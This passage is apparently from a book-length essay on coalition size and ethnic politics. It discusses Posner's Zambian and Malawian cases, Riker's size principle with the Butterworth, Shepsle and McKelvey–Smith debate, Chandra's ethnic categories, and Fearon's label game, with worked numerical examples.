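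The restriction to two-candidate races also matters. With four candidates in a race, the one-party and multi-party figures were nearly the same, and with five or more the difference reversed. Posner attributes this to crowded races splitting the dominant tribe's vote, which gives outsiders a chance. That explains why the gap closes, but less obviously why it reverses.

He deals more successfully with two rival explanations. One is that modernisation made people more or less attached to their tribes, but modernisation moves in one direction, and the salient identity went from language to tribe and back. The other is that hard times drive people towards narrower loyalties, but language was the salient cleavage in both the prosperous 1960s and the poor 1990s, even though Zambia's income per head in 1991 was only about 60% of its 1973 level.

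A third possibility, that the campaign rules pushed candidates towards local appeals, is harder to dismiss. One-party rules confined candidates to official meetings, so the serious campaigning went on secretly, from house to house and village to village. Posner points out that the rules banned all ethnic appeals and favoured neither tribe nor language. Even so, a candidate who has to campaign by bicycle will probably talk about local matters. Comparing countries would help. Posner (2005), *Regime Change and Ethnic Politics in Africa*, a later chapter of the same book, counts more than two dozen African nations that have held parliamentary elections under both one-party and multiparty rules.

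The evidence that the arena shapes the choice of identity is good overall, and it is stronger for the shift from language to tribe than for the shift back. Posner's argument is only about which ethnic identity matters to people who vote on ethnic lines. Many Zambians vote for other reasons, such as a candidate's record or a gift of maize meal.

### Raising the threshold

Plurality rule has no fixed threshold. Bemba-speakers can win with 38% because the next language group has about 30%, but they would lose if their rivals merged. If winning requires more than half the votes, none of Zambia's language groups can win alone. Posner's model as it stands does not cover this case, because it does not allow groups to form alliances. For anyone to win, either a broader category must already exist or leaders must share the spoils with people outside their own group.

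The answer also depends on the number of winners. If a constituency elects several members, one group may win a seat by organising as a tribe while another wins a seat by organising as speakers of a language. Posner concedes that his model then gives no single answer, so it can't be applied directly to proportional representation, where parties win seats roughly in line with their votes.

Malawi changed its threshold in 2020. Its Constitutional Court annulled the 2019 presidential election, which Peter Mutharika had won with less than 39% of the vote, and held that a winner needs more than half. For the re-run that June, Lazarus Chakwera, who led Banda's old party, formed an alliance with Saulos Chilima, who had come third in 2019, and several smaller parties. Chakwera won with about 59%, and both the mainly Chewa centre and the mainly Tumbuka north backed him.

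This fits the size argument fairly well. Chewas, at 28%, could hope to come first in a crowded field but could not reach half on their own, and under the new rule the two peoples Posner had found to be adversaries voted for the same man. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the court had annulled the earlier vote over widespread irregularities, which gave many people a reason to vote against Mutharika that had nothing to do with the threshold.

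Malawi's election of September 2025 had the same threshold but reversed the previous result, returning Mutharika to office with about 57% of the vote. Chilima had died the year before, his party had left the alliance, and prices had risen steeply. The majority rule explains why each winner needed support from well beyond one people or region, but not why the winning side changed. Zambia has also required its presidents to win more than half the votes since a constitutional amendment of 2016. Easterners, at just over 20% of the population, fall far short of that, so the rule makes them useful partners in several possible majorities but doesn't show which one they will join.

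### Moving the boundary

A new border can change the prediction by removing some of the competitors. Before 1953 the Indian state of Madras included both Tamil-speakers and Telugu-speakers, and its main political division was between them. After the Telugu-speaking area became a separate state, politics there centred on rivalry between two Telugu-speaking castes, the Kammas and the Reddis, and between the coast and the inland region of Telangana. Posner describes a similar change at the end of colonial rule. The main division was between colonisers and colonised while the colonisers were competing for power, and after they left, the colonised divided by language, religion, region or tribe.

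This works only if the groups are unevenly spread. Tribes and languages in Zambia are concentrated in particular places, so a group's share of a constituency can be very different from its share of the nation. Women are about half of the nation and of almost every constituency, so shrinking the arena doesn't change their share, and Posner accepts that his model is of little use for gender. An AI lineage with the same share of every market would be in the same position.

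Indonesia shows that redrawing a boundary can also change how dangerous a division is. The country has over a thousand self-reported ethnic groups, and its government began creating new districts in the late 1990s. *The Political Boundaries of Ethnic Divisions* (Bazzi and Gudgeon, 2021) treats this policy as an experiment and compares conflict under the old and new borders. Redrawing borders along group lines reduced conflict overall. But where the new borders increased ethnic polarisation, the reduction disappeared or conflict rose. Polarisation is high when a few large groups make up most of the population, and highest when there are two groups of equal size.

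In a district with five groups of 20,000 people each, no group can win alone. If two of them get a district of their own, each becomes half of the electorate and needs only a few more votes to control the budget. Neither group has moved or grown, but each now has one obvious rival. Gudgeon told the American Economic Association that changing the boundaries within which groups compete may ease or deepen divisions between them for a long time.

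Polarisation also led to more violence around majoritarian elections, in which the winner takes everything, but had little effect around proportional ones, where less was at stake. This agrees with the size argument, since being just short of half matters most when half wins everything. However, because Bazzi and Gudgeon measured violence, their results do not show whether people switched from one identity to another. They support the claim that boundaries and thresholds affect how hard groups fight, which is only part of what Posner's argument needs.

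### Signs that the arena is wrong

Allies in one contest are sometimes opponents in another at the same time. In the late 1960s, Bemba-speakers from Luapula Province and Northern Province were part of the same governing coalition. But in 1969 Luapula politicians wrote to the president to complain that Northerners were getting the best jobs, and they refused a Northern candidate for one of their seats even though he spoke Bemba. In the 1990s, with a Luapulan as president, Luapulans held an average of three of the six top posts, and the Northerners complained.

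Posner's model assumes that the winners share equally, so it rules out a quarrel among them over the proceeds. He replies that people will stay in the coalition as long as they expect more from it than from an outsider's victory. That seems right, but it means there were two arenas, one for control of the government and one for dividing the proceeds, and each needs its own prediction.

The arena depends on who can still change the outcome, not just on where people vote. In 1973, someone who looked only at the ballot papers would have seen a national vote for president and predicted a contest between language groups, but the Central Committee had already settled the matter. Nor is a multi-party race for a parliamentary seat just a local affair. Posner notes that Franklin Roosevelt never carried his home county in New York, because its mostly Protestant voters of English descent saw him as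 the candidate of the Italians, Irish and Jews.

The arena is hardest to fix when the competitors are trying to move its boundary. Kaunda announced the end of multi-party politics in 1972, after a breakaway party had threatened his support among Bemba-speakers. The official reason was to stop violence between parties, and Posner found no evidence that Kaunda wanted to change which ethnic identity mattered. His decision still shows that a ruler who may lose in one arena can sometimes close it. In Madras, Telugu-speakers were a minority whose main demand was a state of their own, so counting heads within Madras would have missed what they wanted. They got their state because the national parliament created it.

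## Working out how large a coalition must be

A leader who needs 51 votes out of 100 can stop recruiting at 51 or carry on to 80. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the American political scientist William Riker argued that a sensible leader stops at 51. This contradicted the economist Anthony Downs, who had assumed five years earlier that politicians try to win as many votes as possible. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle (2001), in *William Harrison Riker*, a memoir of Riker's career, the two men disagreed about what politicians want. Downs's politicians want only to hold office and don't mind what they have to promise to get it. Riker's want to control the benefits that come with office, and every extra supporter has to be given a share of them.

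### The principle and its conditions

Riker stated his size principle twice, once for games and once for real politics. In the version for games, only minimum winning coalitions form if five conditions hold. There must be more than two players, since two players can't form a coalition against anyone. The game must be zero-sum, so the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. Players must be able to make side payments, which means paying one another for support. They must be rational, which for Riker meant choosing whatever brings the larger payoff. They must also have perfect information, so that a leader knows who has joined whom.

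Real politics seldom meets all five, and the second version is looser. *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (Damiani 2026), a chapter of a book about Riker, quotes it: in situations similar to such games, people create coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". The word "believe" matters because a leader who misjudges the count can build an oversized coalition without breaking the principle.

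Game theorists had doubts about Riker's book before it was published. Damiani found that Oskar Morgenstern, who had co-developed the theory Riker was using, advised Princeton's university press to reject it and complained that even its outline of game theory contained misunderstandings. Martin Shubik, who refereed the manuscript for Yale, recommended publication but thought Riker relied too heavily on the zero-sum condition. He thought much of the argument would also hold where people's interests conflict without being exactly opposed.

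### Dividing one unit by majority

Suppose five people vote on how to divide one unit of money, and three votes are enough. If all five share it, each gets a fifth. Any four could instead vote themselves a quarter each and leave the fifth with nothing. Any three of those four could then raise their shares to a third. The coalition can't get any smaller, because two people can't win.

The same reasoning works for any number of people. If *m* votes are needed and a coalition has *s* members, each member gets 1/*s* of the prize. Dropping one member raises everyone else's share to 1/(*s* − 1), so the remaining members gain by dropping people as long as *s* is larger than *m*. But the gain shrinks quickly as groups grow. Going from four members to three raises each share by a twelfth of the prize, while going from 52 to 51 raises it by only 1/2,652.

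The argument also holds when shares are unequal. If everyone has one vote, a coalition with at least one vote to spare can lose any single member and still win. Since the shares add up to one, at least one member must receive something, and the others could throw him out and split his share, so no oversized coalition is safe from losing a member this way.

To make the example zero-sum, suppose each person first pays a fifth of a unit into the pot. Three winners then gain two-fifths between them, four winners gain one-fifth, and five gain nothing, because they just get their own money back. This is why Riker treated a coalition of everybody as worthless.

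The result depends on what a new member adds. If three people can win 30 and a fourth would bring in another 15, each gets 11.25 instead of 10, so they should let him in. They should keep him out if he would bring in only 5, because each would then get 8.75. Riker accepted that a coalition's winnings might rise with its size up to some peak, in which case he ruled out only coalitions larger than that. His stricter conclusion, which rules out every coalition above the minimum size, applies where total winnings stay flat or fall as members join.

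What happens after the first expulsion also matters. The economist Konstantin Sonin and his co-authors studied a society in which people have guns instead of votes. A stronger group can eliminate a weaker one and take the whole pie, and a subgroup of the winners can then do the same to its partners. Suppose that three people have 3, 4 and 5 guns. Any two of them can eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two could then eliminate the weaker. The weaker one expects this and refuses to take part, so all three stay together even though any two would be enough. The winners in the voting example don't face this risk, because three winners can't shrink to two.

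### A parliament of five parties

Real coalitions often consist of blocs of different sizes. Suppose five parties hold 5, 40, 26, 25 and 4 seats in a parliament of 100, where a coalition needs 51 seats to win. Sixteen combinations can win, but every member is necessary in only three of them. If the partners divide ministries in proportion to their seats, they get the following shares.

| Coalition | Total seats | 40-seat party | 26-seat party | 25-seat party |
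|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 + 26 | 66 | 61% | 39% | none |
| 40 + 25 | 65 | 62% | none | 38% |
| 26 + 25 | 51 | none | 51% | 49% |

The parties of 26 and 25 each do best in coalition with the other, so they should govern together and leave out the largest party. Neither of the two small parties is ever needed.

All three coalitions in the table are minimum winning coalitions in the sense that none has a spare member: each would lose its majority if either party left. Only the third is minimal in the sense of having the smallest total size. The two senses are equivalent when everyone has one vote, as in the division among five people, but can differ when blocs vary in size. Which sense applies can decide whether the biggest bloc wins or loses. *Minimal winning coalitions in weighted-majority voting games* reports a result by Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn that players with more votes tend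 to have more bargaining power if any coalition without a spare member can form, but that the trend reverses for a narrower kind of minimal coalition.

The prediction of 26 + 25 depends on sharing by seats, which is hard to reconcile with Riker's condition that players can pay one another. The largest party could offer the 26-seat party 60% of the ministries and keep 40% for itself, and both would be better off than under the coalition of 51. The 25-seat party could then make a better offer, and the bidding need never end, since any two of the three parties can win and so none is worth more as a partner than the others. When blocs can bargain freely over shares, the argument implies only that the coalition will have no spare member. Predicting the smallest total also requires something that keeps shares close to size, such as a custom or a rule that spreads benefits evenly over all the winners'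 supporters. Posner's assumption that the winners share equally does this for Zambia's tribes and language groups.

Riker's best-known historical example shows both senses. In the US presidential election of 1824 no candidate won a majority, so the House of Representatives chose the president in 1825, with one vote for each of the 24 states. By Riker's count John Quincy Adams had nine states, Andrew Jackson seven, and William Crawford and Henry Clay four each. Clay was no longer eligible but could transfer his support. Adams and Clay formed a coalition and won with 13 states, the exact minimum, and Clay became secretary of state. Jackson could have won with both Crawford and Clay, but that coalition would have had 15 states and split the rewards three ways.

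This fits, but Adams and Crawford would also have had 13, so size alone doesn't explain why Clay was the partner. Clay's dislike of Jackson might have been enough to decide the matter. *Coalition Formation Theories Revisited* (2006) tested theories on a broader set of cases, using data about which parties form governments. The theory that the smallest coalition forms predicted more cases correctly than the theory that parties try to maximise their voting power. A theory that ideological neighbours join together also did better than the voting-power theory.

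### Buying a way back in

Butterworth (1971) made the main objection to Riker's proof in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*. He pointed out that a member about to be thrown out may be willing to give the others more in order to stay. His example is a zero-sum game with five players, in which three winners gain 30 between them and four gain 20. By the size principle three players should win, with 10 each, while the two losers lose 15 each. But one of the losers could offer to join and accept a loss of 13, which would let the three winners have 11 each. He would be better off by 2 and each of them by 1, so they have no reason to refuse.

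Riker's *Comment on Butterworth* (1971) replies that this gives three players 33 when three players are worth only 30 under the rules. That doesn't seem to answer the objection, because the three win 33 only with a fourth player's money. Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, a later chapter of the same book, follows the argument from there. Two losers lose 15 each, but a player who loses alone loses 20. When the fourth player changes sides, the fifth therefore loses 5 more, which pays for the gains of the other four.

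Butterworth proposed replacing Riker's principle with a weaker one that limits the number of players who gain rather than the size of the coalition. In his example, the winning side can have four members, but only three of them profit. For predicting political alliances, this undermines Riker less than it may seem to, because it still implies that the benefits go to a narrow group. Banda followed something like this pattern when he defined Chewa broadly but distributed loans and development money narrowly.

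However, the player who pays the bribe has a better option. *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* (1974), a rejoinder by Kenneth Shepsle, notes that this outsider could instead persuade two of the winners to form a new coalition of three. If the players are A to E, the game might then go as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C win | 10 | 10 | 10 | −15 | −15 |
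| D pays to join them | 11 | 11 | 11 | −13 | −20 |
| A, B and D drop C | 12 | 12 | −15 | 6 | −15 |

A, B and D all gain from the last move, so the winning side is back to three. But C now has a strong reason to offer someone a better deal. This starts the process again, so the coalition keeps returning to the minimum size without staying there.

In *On the Size of Winning Coalitions* (1974), Shepsle argued that neither Riker nor Butterworth had said what would count as a settled outcome, and that without this nobody can say which coalition will last. Riker had relied on the oldest definition in game theory, the stable set, which is a collection of ways to divide the winnings. In Butterworth's game, the stable set gives 10 to each of three players and divides a loss of 30 between the other two, each losing between 10 and 20. But it doesn't specify who is allied with whom, and Shepsle showed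 that coalitions of three, four or five could all produce such a division.

Shepsle then added conditions, including that a coalition must receive at least what it is worth. Another, taken from the bargaining set, was that whenever one player can credibly threaten to leave for a better deal, the player he threatens must have an equally credible answer. These conditions left only one kind of outcome in the five-player game, in which three players share the gains equally and the other two share the losses equally. He still called minimum winning coalitions "unstable equilibrium points", because the forces at work "drive winning coalitions toward minimal size, but fail to keep them at that point". The added conditions kept them there, and he had worked through only five-player games.

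### A proof, and what it assumes

Richard McKelvey, a former student of Riker's, and Richard Smith wrote a more general proof in 1975. According to Damiani, they found two technical faults in Shepsle's version but thought he was on the right track. Their proof's central condition is that every subset of a coalition must receive at least what it could win by itself.

In Butterworth's game, this condition rules out coalitions of four. A group of four contains four different trios, and each trio could win 30 alone, so the trios' payoffs would have to add up to at least 120. But each player belongs to three of the trios, so the payoffs add up to only three times the group's total winnings of 20, or 60. No division of the 20 can satisfy the condition, with or without bribes.

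McKelvey and Smith generalised this in two theorems. In games where a coalition either wins or loses, a winning coalition either has no spare member or contains people who would do just as well outside it. In games where only a coalition's size matters, every winning coalition is minimal as long as an extra member adds less than the average share. Both results are consistent with the case of dividing one unit, where a spare member is safe only if he gets nothing.

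The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the condition, which assumes that any group of members can walk out at any time and collect the full prize. In politics, members who do this may lose their reputation, break a contract or start a fight, and these risks can keep a surplus member in the coalition. According to Shepsle's notes, game theorists working on the bargaining set had already begun to relax the same requirement. McKelvey and Smith never published the paper. Damiani suggests that once the principle was exact, it lost much of its simplicity and predictive power.

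### Where the principle holds

Two other critics asked which games satisfy the principle without any such condition. Frohlich (1975), in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions*, found that the principle holds only where the losers have nothing to gain by joining forces with each other. Hardin (1976), in *Hollow Victory*, similarly found that every loser must do as badly in a losing group as he would alone.

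This explains why the division of one unit gave such a clean result. A person outside the winning coalition gets nothing, whether alone or in company, so he has no loss to avoid and nothing to offer for his place. In Butterworth's game two losers together lose 30, while each on his own would lose 20. A loser therefore loses less in company than alone, and that difference gives him something to gain by buying his way into the winning side. The first game seems closer when the stakes are a stock of government jobs. The second seems closer when losers face punishment that they could partly resist together, such as expropriation or violence, and we should then expect some larger coalitions that include people who paid for protection.

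Hardin also argued that the evidence was against Riker. David Koehler had claimed that the principle explains voting in the US House of Representatives. Hardin estimated from Koehler's own figures that the average winning side was probably near 74%, when a little over 50% is enough, and more than 20% of House votes were nearly unanimous. He concluded that the House doesn't generally play the kind of game the principle describes. That seems right, since many bills divide no spoils, and a member can vote for a bill that is going to pass without taking anything from its sponsors. But it also suggests that the principle applies narrowly, because legislatures were among the places it was supposed to apply.

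Evidence from the US Supreme Court is mixed. Five of its nine judges can issue a majority opinion, and David Rohde had argued that they tend to form groups of exactly five. Hardin found that the raw data didn't support this. Rohde then separated the cases he thought threatened the Court from the rest. In the threatening cases, unanimous and very large majorities were more common than chance would produce. In the other cases, groups of five were more common than chance would produce, but oddly, so were groups of eight and nine. This evidence is weak because Rohde himself decided which cases were threatening.

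Counting members also treats them as interchangeable, which they often aren't. Shepsle noted that a majority in a legislature usually can't win without a majority of the relevant committee. An analyst has to check for such necessary members before working out a minimum size.

Riker answered in *The Minimum Winning Coalition* (1977), using the bargaining set, which his original proof had lacked. He thanked Richard Smith, presumably McKelvey's co-author, for pointing out its relevance. A reply by Hardin (1977) drew on the same theory. The two sides disagreed less about the algebra than about whether real coalitions behave as the theory's conditions require.

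The principle therefore doesn't hold as a law, but when winners divide a fixed prize and can easily drop partners, each of them gains from having fewer partners. Even in Butterworth's counterexample, only three of the five players gain. Other forces can outweigh this incentive, and it weakens as the group grows, since each expulsion then adds less to each remaining member's share.

### Paying for spare members

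Uncertainty is one of those forces, and Riker built it into his theory. He imagined 101 voters, 51 of whom are needed to win. Two loyal blocs have 48 each, and five people are uncommitted, so each bloc needs three of the five. If a bloc can't tell who will keep a promise, Riker argued, it should make offers to four or five of them. He hypothesised more generally that the worse leaders' information is, the larger the coalitions they will try to form.

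He made his argument in words, but a numerical example illustrates it. Suppose each uncommitted voter keeps a promise with 80% probability, independently of the others. A bloc that needs three more votes and recruits exactly three voters wins about 51% of the time. With four recruits the chance is 82%, and with five it is 94%. If everyone recruited is promised an equal share, going from three recruits to five cuts each share from 1/51 to 1/53 of the prize, a loss of less than 4%. Even if each recruit were 99% reliable, one spare would still be worth having.

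In a small group, the same insurance reduces each member's share by more. A leader who needs two partners in a group of five could recruit a third as a reserve, but this would cut each share from a third to a quarter. If each partner is 80% reliable, the reserve is just worth adding, but at 90% it isn't. So we should expect coalitions to be close to the minimum size where a few players know each other well, and larger where there are many players or their loyalty is hard to check. In the parliament of five parties, a government with 51 seats loses its majority if one member defects. Adding the party with four seats would reduce the 26-seat party's share by about four percentage points, but the added security may be worth it.

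Damiani objects that Riker never explained why the richer bloc shouldn't offer three people more money. Paying more might be cheaper than hiring spares if it makes recruits more reliable. Whether it does depends on why they are unreliable. More money may hold someone tempted by a rival offer, but it helps less when a recruit is ill on the day or his followers don't obey him.

A more serious worry is that the principle can't be tested if leaders aim for the size they believe they need, because any oversized coalition can then be put down to their caution. To address this, Riker proposed looking at leaders who know they have more support than they need. The principle gains support if they try to shed members and fails if they don't.

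Riker's main case was the United States after the War of 1812. The Federalist Party collapsed, and nearly every politician claimed to belong to the Democratic-Republicans. When Jackson became president in 1829, he drove some of them out and picked fights with others, which Riker read as shrinking a coalition that had grown too large to be useful. He also pointed to the alliances that broke up after the victories of 1815 and 1945, and to independence movements that split once the colonisers had left. These cases fit his argument, but Riker chose them himself. An alliance against Napoleon or Hitler also loses its purpose once he is beaten, so its members might have fallen out even if there had been nothing to divide.

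## Listing the identities on offer and who can be kept out

A leader who needs 51 votes out of 100 also has to specify which 51 voters he wants. On a committee he can name them, but in a national election he can't campaign on a list of several million names. He needs a label that shows people whether they are in his coalition and keeps everyone else out once he starts handing out jobs. To predict his choice, an analyst has to list the labels he could use and cross off those that anyone could adopt the day after the victory.

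Listing the identities on offer and working out who can be kept out are both harder than they sound, because people can truthfully describe themselves in far more ways than a census records, and few labels are completely closed to outsiders.

### Attributes and categories

*What Is Ethnic Identity and Does It Matter?* (Chandra 2006) separates attributes from categories, which earlier writers had tended to confuse. An attribute is a feature of a person, such as skin colour, a surname or a parent's birthplace. A category is a label with a rule about which attributes qualify someone for it. Chandra calls a category ethnic when the qualifying attributes come by descent or are believed to. She also requires that brothers and sisters qualify together, which rules out "female". She admits this restriction is somewhat arbitrary and says she imposes it to match how political scientists already use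 the word "ethnic".

Her example is Helen, an imaginary woman who is a composite of characters from a study of West Indian immigrants in New York. Helen was born in Trinidad to parents of African origin. She has a high school diploma, serves food for $25,000 a year, votes Democrat and speaks French with her Haitian husband. In New York she can call herself black by pointing to her skin colour and parentage, or West Indian by pointing to her birth on an English-speaking island. She can switch between these in a single conversation because she already has the attributes for both. If being German depends on birth, she can't call herself German, however much she would gain by it.

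Chandra calls this "constrained change". People can change identity quickly within their repertoire, because they only have to stress one existing attribute instead of another, but change outside it is slow because the attributes themselves have to change. Helen would need medical help to change her skin colour, or a large number of observers would have to start seeing the same shade differently. Surnames and ancestral religions are easier to revise, especially for migrants, whose new neighbours can't check their claims. Attributes that people acquire during their lives are usually easier still. Helen could earn a master's degree without hiding her high school diploma, but to claim she was born in America she would have to deny that she was born in Trinidad.

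Chandra calls an attribute "sticky" if it is hard to change. She claims only that inherited attributes are stickier on average, since land or an accent can be harder to change than a surname. She also thinks inherited attributes are easier to see on average. Strangers can learn something from Helen's face, name and speech at any hour, but they can see what her job is only while she is in uniform. There are exceptions, such as gang members' tattoos, which are easy to see but not inherited. Strangers can also misread what they see. They might take Helen for a Nigerian or a Brazilian, and a shade of skin that Americans call black might be brown to Brazilians.

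Someone dividing a prize needs an attribute that is both sticky, so that outsiders can't acquire it, and visible, so that the official who hands out the jobs can easily tell who has it. An ancestral religion that leaves no trace in a name or an accent is sticky in principle, but it protects the winners poorly because anyone can claim to have been born into it.

### A list for the invented province

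In the invented province of 100 voters, 70 speak River and 30 speak Hill, while 55 are Catholic and 45 are Protestant. There are 42 River-speaking Catholics, 28 River-speaking Protestants, 13 Hill-speaking Catholics and 17 Hill-speaking Protestants. These two attributes, with two values each, allow the following categories.

| Category | Voters | More than 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| River-speaker | 70 | yes |
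| Hill-speaker | 30 | no |
| Catholic | 55 | yes |
| Protestant | 45 | no |
| River-speaker and Catholic | 42 | no |
| River-speaker and Protestant | 28 | no |
| Hill-speaker and Catholic | 13 | no |
| Hill-speaker and Protestant | 17 | no |
| River-speaker or Catholic | 83 | yes |
| River-speaker or Protestant | 87 | yes |
| Hill-speaker or Catholic | 72 | yes |
| Hill-speaker or Protestant | 58 | yes |
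| Everyone | 100 | yes |

Seven of the 13 categories could win a majority vote. The smallest of the seven is "Catholic", so the size argument still favours religion. But "Hill-speaker or Protestant", which includes everyone except the River-speaking Catholics, is only slightly larger at 58. The 13 Hill-speaking Catholics belong to both categories and so decide between them. With equal shares they do slightly better as Catholics (1/55 of the prize each) than in the alliance with the Protestants (1/58), but a small concession from the Protestants could reverse that. At a two-thirds threshold "River-speaker" is the smallest winner, as before, but "Hill-speaker or Catholic" has only two more voters.

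*A Baseline Model of Change in an Activated Ethnic Demography* (2012), a chapter of Chandra's *Constructivist Theories of Ethnic Politics*, generalises this kind of list. It treats politicians as "combinatorial entrepreneurs", who combine attributes until they have a category of minimum winning size. A population's full repertoire is the complete list of categories that its attributes allow. If the repertoire contains more than one category of minimum winning size, the politically active category can change. The chapter concludes that such a change is possible in most populations, and that where it is possible, it is usually possible for every individual. The province fits this pattern, since even the 17 Hill-speaking Protestants, who are in the minority on both language and religion, belong to the category of 58.

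Political scientists had often approached the question by asking whether cleavages coincide or cross-cut, meaning that someone's religion is a poor guide to his language. In the chapter's model, this distinction doesn't predict whether change is possible. That depends on how many people have each combination of attributes, which is why the province example included four figures and not just the two splits.

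The table still leaves out two categories. In principle any set of the four blocks is a category, which makes 15. The missing two would join River-speaking Catholics with Hill-speaking Protestants (59 voters) and River-speaking Protestants with Hill-speaking Catholics (41). Nobody would have a word for either. A third attribute with two values would give eight blocks and 255 possible sets, most of which would also have no name. In practice people choose from the labels that they and their neighbours already recognise, and this much shorter list is the *operative repertoire*.

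The prediction depends heavily on this restriction. With 255 sets to choose from, an analyst who already knows who won can nearly always find one that contains the winners and makes up a little over half the population, then claim that size explains the result. The analyst therefore has to list the available identities before looking at the result, using censuses, newspapers, party names and everyday speech. Posner's predictions for Zambia were testable largely because his model allowed each person only two identities.

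An operative repertoire can also grow. In 1990, India's central government introduced the category "Other Backward Caste" for people with certain surnames or ancestral occupations. According to Chandra, 52% of Indians classified themselves as Backward within a few years, and others classified them that way too. Their parents had never belonged to the category because it did not exist, although the attributes that defined it did.

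A new category with 52% of the population is weaker evidence for the size argument than it looks. A government commission had already estimated 52% in 1980, so the figure may describe who was eligible for the label more than who embraced it. Officials introduced the category to reserve government jobs for its members, not to win an election, and Backward Caste voters have since divided among many parties. The case is good evidence that a label can spread quickly when people already have the attributes for it, but not that anyone chose its size.

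### Counting heads in India

Voters also use such labels. Chandra's *Why Ethnic Parties Succeed* studies what she calls patronage-democracies, where the state monopolises access to jobs and services and elected officials have discretion over who gets them. Suppose a villager in India, her main case, wants a job as a schoolteacher. He learns little from party manifestos, because politicians will decide case by case. So he looks at who runs each party and prefers the one where his own group has the most people in those positions. He then estimates how many voters belong to that group, and votes for the party only if there are enough of them to carry it to a winning or influential position. Chandra calls this an ethnic head count.

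She concludes that an ethnic party is likely to succeed in such a democracy if it meets two conditions. It must have competitive rules for promotion, so that ambitious people from the target group can rise to positions where voters will count them. The group must also be larger than the "threshold of winning or leverage" that the electoral system sets. Leverage means having enough votes to bargain with, even if the party can't govern alone. Including leverage extends the size argument to cases such as the Chewas of Malawi, who are worth organising at 28% of the population.

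Chandra measures a party's success by the share of its target group that votes for it, and a party succeeds fully if it wins at least a majority of the group over successive elections. The size condition is therefore not true by definition, because a party for a tiny caste could in principle win every member's vote without ever holding office. She predicts that such a party will usually fail, because its supporters will see that they are too few to win and vote for someone else.

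Chandra defines an ethnic party by whom it excludes. Nigeria's Action Group in 1960 was an ethnic party because it brought together the Oyo, Ijebu, Egba and Ekiti as Yorubas and excluded everyone else. Malaysia's National Front in 1995 also combined several groups, but Chandra counts it as multiethnic because it included parties from all the main ones (Malays, Chinese and Indians). Counting the groups inside a party would not separate the two kinds, because nearly every "single" group is made up of smaller ones.

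Chandra argues that an election's result isn't foregone just because voters count heads. When the choice of category decides who wins, politicians who lose under one category have every reason to promote another. The invented province supports her argument, since its Protestants lose if people count by religion but could win in an alliance with Hill-speakers. But a politician who promotes a new category needs thousands of voters to adopt it at the same time, and each will hesitate until he thinks the others will adopt it.

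### Fearon's game of labels

Fearon (1999), in *Why Ethnic Politics and “Pork” Tend to Go Together*, turns this problem into a game that a country's whole electorate plays.

1. Everyone votes at the same moment for a social label. Any label in everyday use will do, from "used car salesmen" to "human beings".

2. The label with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties.

3. Everyone whom the winning label describes gets an equal share of a prize, say $10 million, whether or not they voted for it.

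A voter can never gain by choosing a label that doesn't describe him, and he can lose by it, so we can assume that nobody does. With 100 voters, a win for "human beings" pays each of them 1/100 of the prize, or $100,000. If a closed category with 52 members wins instead, each member gets 1/52, or about $192,000. Since the 52 can outvote the other 48 and all gain by doing so, the closed category beats "human beings". By the same reasoning, a smaller closed majority beats a larger one, so the smallest is "unbeatable" in Fearon's terms. Riker's incentive to shrink the coalition therefore applies to labels too.

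(Fearon's written definition is slightly off. He says that one category beats another if it has more members and pays them better, but 52 is fewer than 100. His argument works if "beats" means that more people gain from the change than lose by it.)

A coalition competing for government jobs and contracts can't limit its membership if anyone can adopt its label. If Chicago's city jobs go to Democrats, people will become Democrats until each person's share is hardly worth having. Ethnic labels work better because they depend on how other people classified one's parents, which is hard to change. Fearon uses this to explain why so many of these coalitions are ethnic.

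Fearon offers his explanation based on descent as an improvement on two suggestions by the political scientist Robert Bates. Bates pointed out that members of an ethnic group often live close together and so want the same roads and schools, and that a common language makes them easier to organise. Fearon replies that many ethnic rivals live side by side, that Serbs and Croats share a language, and that Mohammed Ali Jinnah, the founder of Pakistan, did not speak the language he championed very well. An ethnic group may lack its own territory or language, but it must have a descent rule to be ethnic, so an explanation based on descent should apply to all ethnic groups.

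### Why the unbeatable label may not win

The players in this game can't talk to one another, so each has to guess which label the others will choose while they try to guess his. Fearon compares this to a puzzle by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York City without having agreed on a place. Schelling answered that they will look for a spot that stands out to both. In a game among all Americans, "Republican" and "Democrat" would be much better guesses than "professor" and "blue-eyed".

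The game therefore has many equilibria, outcomes where no single player can do better by changing their own vote. Fearon gives two conditions for a label to win in equilibrium: all its members vote for it, and every non-member votes for a label that receives at least two fewer votes. A label can therefore win without a majority. In the invented province, suppose all 30 Hill-speakers vote "Hill-speaker", the 28 River-speaking Protestants vote "Protestant", and the 42 River-speaking Catholics divide evenly between "Catholic" and "River-speaker". The totals are 30, 28, 21 and 21, so the Hill-speakers share the whole prize. The other 70 people get nothing, and none of them can change this alone, because one extra vote for "Protestant" would bring it only to 29.

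Fearon remarks that even political science professors could win in the United States if everyone else failed badly enough to coordinate. Several politicians would then urge people to unite against the professors, but each under a different label. He saw something like this in Kenya, where Luos and Kikuyus had failed to unite against a Kalenjin president in the most recent election when he wrote.

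A politician can try to get closer to the ideal coalition size by inventing a joint label, such as "Kikuyu-Luo", but each added label makes the coalition harder to explain, advertise and pay. Otherwise he could keep adding labels until he had a list of individuals, and mass politics doesn't work that way. Fearon suggests representing this difficulty as a loss from the prize that grows with the number of labels, though he doesn't say how fast. Suppose that one existing label covers 60 voters and a combination of two covers 52. The combination pays its members more only if joining the labels wastes less than about 13% of the prize. A combination of five or six labels would have to be much closer to the ideal size than its simpler rivals to be worthwhile.

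### The cost of getting in

Most labels are neither fully open nor fully closed, and Fearon extends the model by letting anyone join the winning category at a cost *c*. If the whole prize is 1 and the category has *m* members, each receives 1/*m*. When *c* is less than 1/*m*, outsiders gain by joining, and they keep joining until the share falls to *c*. The category then has *m*′ = 1/*c* members.

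With the $10 million prize and 52 winners, each share is about $192,000. If it costs $125,000 to become a member, the group grows to 80, where a share is also worth $125,000. The original winners lose about a third of their shares. The 28 newcomers gain nothing, since each spends as much as he receives, and together they use up $3.5 million getting in. If entry costs $200,000, nobody joins and the category stays at 52.

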